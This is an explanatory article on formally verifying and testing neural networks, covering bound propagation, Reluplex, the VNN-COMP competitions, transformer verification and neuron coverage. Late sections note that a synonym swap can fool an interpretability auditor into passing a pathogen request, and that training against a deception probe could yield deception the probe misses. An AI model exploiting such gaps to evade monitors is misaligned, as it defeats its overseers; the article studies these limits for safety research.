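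A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each on a scale with 256 levels. If ε is one level, each value can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test. A proof covers them all, but it doesn't extend to other photographs or show that the label is right.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

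a = ReLU(x − 0.5)

b = ReLU(0.5 − x)

y = a + b

The claim is that y never exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

For the full range of x, this proves only that y ≤ 1. The bound is loose because a reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and b only at x = 0, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. If we split the range at x = 0.5, one neuron is off in each half, so y ≤ 0.5 in both. The two halves cover every possible x, so this proves the claim.

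Verification researchers call the layer-by-layer calculation bound propagation, and the splitting branching. Better bounds reduce the need to branch. When a neuron's input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a straight line limits its output:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5 (z + 0.5)

This gives a ≤ 0.5x and b ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.5 without any split. If bounds fail to prove a claim, the claim may still be true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that loose approximations can cause these methods to make silly mistakes, but that the methods work well in practice.

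Each split fixes one neuron as on or off. If n neurons could be either, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Their tool, also called Reluplex, avoided most of that growth in practice. It searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. It writes the network as a set of equations, starts from trial values that may violate them, and repairs one violation at a time. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only after repairing that neuron five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, bounds on the values of the others often determined whether they were on or off. If every case ends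 in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks, with 300 neurons each, replaced a 2-gigabyte table with less than 3 megabytes of weights. The networks take the positions and speeds of two aircraft and advise either a turn or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the simulated cases. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four.

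The same networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The competition had 13 entries, compared with eight teams in the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those above with branching, and runs on graphics chips. It solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Here are some of its results:

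| Networks | Weights in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

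The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, so the tool has little to bound. The transformer problems allow changes to the whole image, and the organisers of that test had removed the easy ones.

Training a network to make proofs easier can also reduce its accuracy. One such network in the competition, for CIFAR-10 photographs, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survived changes of up to two levels in each pixel value for 66.0% of test images. A similar network, trained for changes of up to eight levels, classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survived those changes for 35.5%.

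Verification tools can have bugs too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, received no penalties, although its developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. However, the organisers usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but nobody can check these from the results because almost none of the problems in that test have a known counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

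Most proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round the results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) collects 912 pieces of network code, from single activation functions to whole networks, to test tools that verify the rounded computation.

### Why transformers are harder

The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and are about 60% accurate on small photographs. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100,000 times as many weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

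One reason is that attention multiplies activations by each other. In an ordinary layer, one factor of each product is a fixed weight, so the result changes in a straight line with the input. In attention, both factors change. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Two flat bounds on their product are

qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k

At q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so the bound q is much closer than the bound k. If the values are swapped, k is the better bound. The smaller of the two is always the best choice, but it is no longer flat, and carrying both options through every layer would multiply the cases. Liu and colleagues therefore write the smaller of q and k as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them apply existing methods for ReLU networks. On ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, this gave tighter results than the previous best method for most of 1,400 problems.

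Two studies from September 2026 prove narrower statements about GPT-2. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that earlier research had given the same role, attending to a repeated name. They tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every number in the prompt's token vectors can shift by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. Part of the difference was already visible on unaltered prompts, where the first head attended to the repeated name in 60 cases and the second in 36. At shifts of 0.002, they could certify neither head. By their estimate, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. For deeper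 layers, the method relies on an error estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far sparse autoencoders can diverge from the model they describe when someone rewords the input. In one example, swapping in a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would have let the request through. For GPT-2, both the proved limit on the autoencoder's error and the errors found by deliberate attacks grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to be easier to verify cut its proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single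 word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's input set from the activations of reworded sentences. They did not prove which activations the earlier layers could produce.

### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to prove more about it with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, a brute-force proof would run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. If a researcher finds that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could instead bound how strongly the model favors one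 number over another for each of 64² = 4,096 pairs, then combine the worst cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model. An accurate explanation gives a higher guarantee or a shorter proof, while a wrong one weakens the guarantee without making it false, so the method also tests explanations.

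The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume the worst case for each unexplained remainder, and these worst-case errors add up even when the real errors would mostly cancel. Larger models would probably have more of these remainders, especially if superposition makes concepts interfere with one another. The experiments also left out MLP blocks, which every ordinary language model has.

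### Test coverage

When engineers can't prove a program correct, they test it and measure code coverage, the share of its lines that run in at least one test. For the faulty `strip_markup`, the test `<b>foo</b>` never reaches line 11, so an engineer reading the coverage report would see a reason to try an input with quotation marks. The input `"foo"` would reveal the fault, but `<b id="x">foo</b>` would not, even though it runs every line, because its output, `foo`, is correct. Full coverage therefore doesn't mean that a program is correct, but a coverage report does show which lines are untested.

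Code coverage is almost meaningless for a standard neural network, because the same code runs on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The survey *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of covering a program's statements. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so unlike code coverage, neuron coverage does separate thorough tests from superficial ones.

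A tester also needs to know when an output is wrong. DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs that make them disagree and activate neurons that earlier tests did not. This method doesn't need a specification, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share.

Tests can reach high neuron coverage and still miss an obvious fault. Suppose the two-neuron network above must always output at least 0.1. Its output falls below 0.1 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The tests x = 0 and x = 1 activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%, but both tests pass and don't detect the fault.

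Later measures are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One divides each neuron's range in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With five sections per neuron, the eight tests x = 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 reach every section for both neurons. All eight pass but miss the fault, which occurs only when both neurons are close to 0 together. Another measure rewards activations outside the range seen in training, the same range that box monitors use for their warnings, so meaningless noise could score well on it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains other measures that look at combinations of neurons, such as whether a change of sign in one neuron alters the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An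 Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool that calculates six such measures.

DeepXplore argued that neuron coverage reflects how comprehensive a set of tests is. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is a limited guide to whether the network itself is robust. A developer therefore has little reason to trust a network more because its tests activated more neurons.

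Researchers have since used coverage mainly to guide the search for tests. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to networks, altering inputs at random and keeping those that increase coverage. Surprise adequacy measures how much a test's activations differ from those produced by the training data. It resembles the monitors that infer invariants, but testers use it before deployment to choose inputs that differ more. It is unclear how much these methods help in practice. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) found almost no evidence on how well testing and debugging tools work in real use. Some of the four researchers they interviewed relied more on print statements and their own scripts than on such tools.

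### Scale and missing specifications

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof can cover a set of prompts without checking each one, but it needs a usable description of the set. Small changes to an image can be described by a range of values for each pixel, but rewordings of a sentence can't be described this way. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has a complete formal definition of robustness for text.

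The second obstacle is knowing what to prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what current tools check "properties" rather than "specifications". A property is a single condition, whereas a full specification would describe all correct behaviour. People can get even a single condition wrong. Katz and colleagues checked that "clear of conflict" was never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

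Honesty is much harder to define. A first attempt might be that, for every prompt, the model never asserts something it believes to be false. To make this exact, someone would have to define which outputs are assertions, as opposed to fiction or role play, and write a formula that calculates what the model believes from its activations. A developer could substitute a probe:

for every prompt in X, the deception probe's score stays below θ

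This statement is exact, and a model with a probe attached is a slightly larger network, so a powerful enough verifier could prove or disprove it. But the proof would be about the probe's score, so it would hold even if the probe had learned to detect the wrong thing. If the developer kept training the model until the proof succeeded, the result could be a model whose deception the probe cannot detect.

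The competition's safeNLP test shows how much a proof can leave out. Part of the test concerns whether a chatbot will admit that it isn't human. The networks are small classifiers, one of which recognises when users ask a chatbot about this. The test's designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The verifier then has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box or the chatbot's answers. Some points in the box may not match any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to questions anyone could ask.

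Scale is the main obstacle to proving that a model never reveals a password or that a compressed model matches the original, but for faults such as deception, the lack of an exact specification is a more basic obstacle. If a verifier could handle a model of any size, developers could prove that the model never prints a certain password in response to any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, or that a compressed version always chooses the same next token as the original. They still could not prove that a model is honest, because they would have no exact definition of honesty to check it against. If someone found an exact, computable definition but verifiers did not improve, nobody could prove that a large model satisfies it, but developers could use it to judge test answers, label examples for probes and confirm alarms.

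### The case for proofs and the case against

Supporters of verification point out that testing cannot show that no failure exists. Katz and colleagues made this argument about simulated flights. Ladner and Althoff make it about attacks on language models, since an attack that finds one bad input can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and colleagues regard formal guarantees as essential for certifying systems whose failures could endanger people. If a proof attempt fails and produces a counterexample, developers have a specific input to debug. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* says that formal tools so far work only on small networks, but expects progress to make proofs of individual properties feasible for models with billions of weights.

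The case against formal proof concerns its computational demands and its relevance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that loose bounds cause frequent false alarms, each of which wastes a large computation. Matthew Daggitt, who works on languages for specifying network properties, warns in the slides for a 2026 talk that merely writing down a network can crash the proof assistants that mathematicians and programmers use. A proof of a narrow property may also give false reassurance about the properties it doesn't cover.

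Some researchers respond by seeking less than certainty. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones, so that unexplained errors can partly cancel. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of a rare harmful output. The simplest such bound comes from sampling. If a developer draws n independent answers and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. A million harmless answers therefore limit the rate to about three in a million, whatever the size of the model. The developer still needs a reliable way to recognise harm, and the bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Only a worst-case proof would cover an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works.
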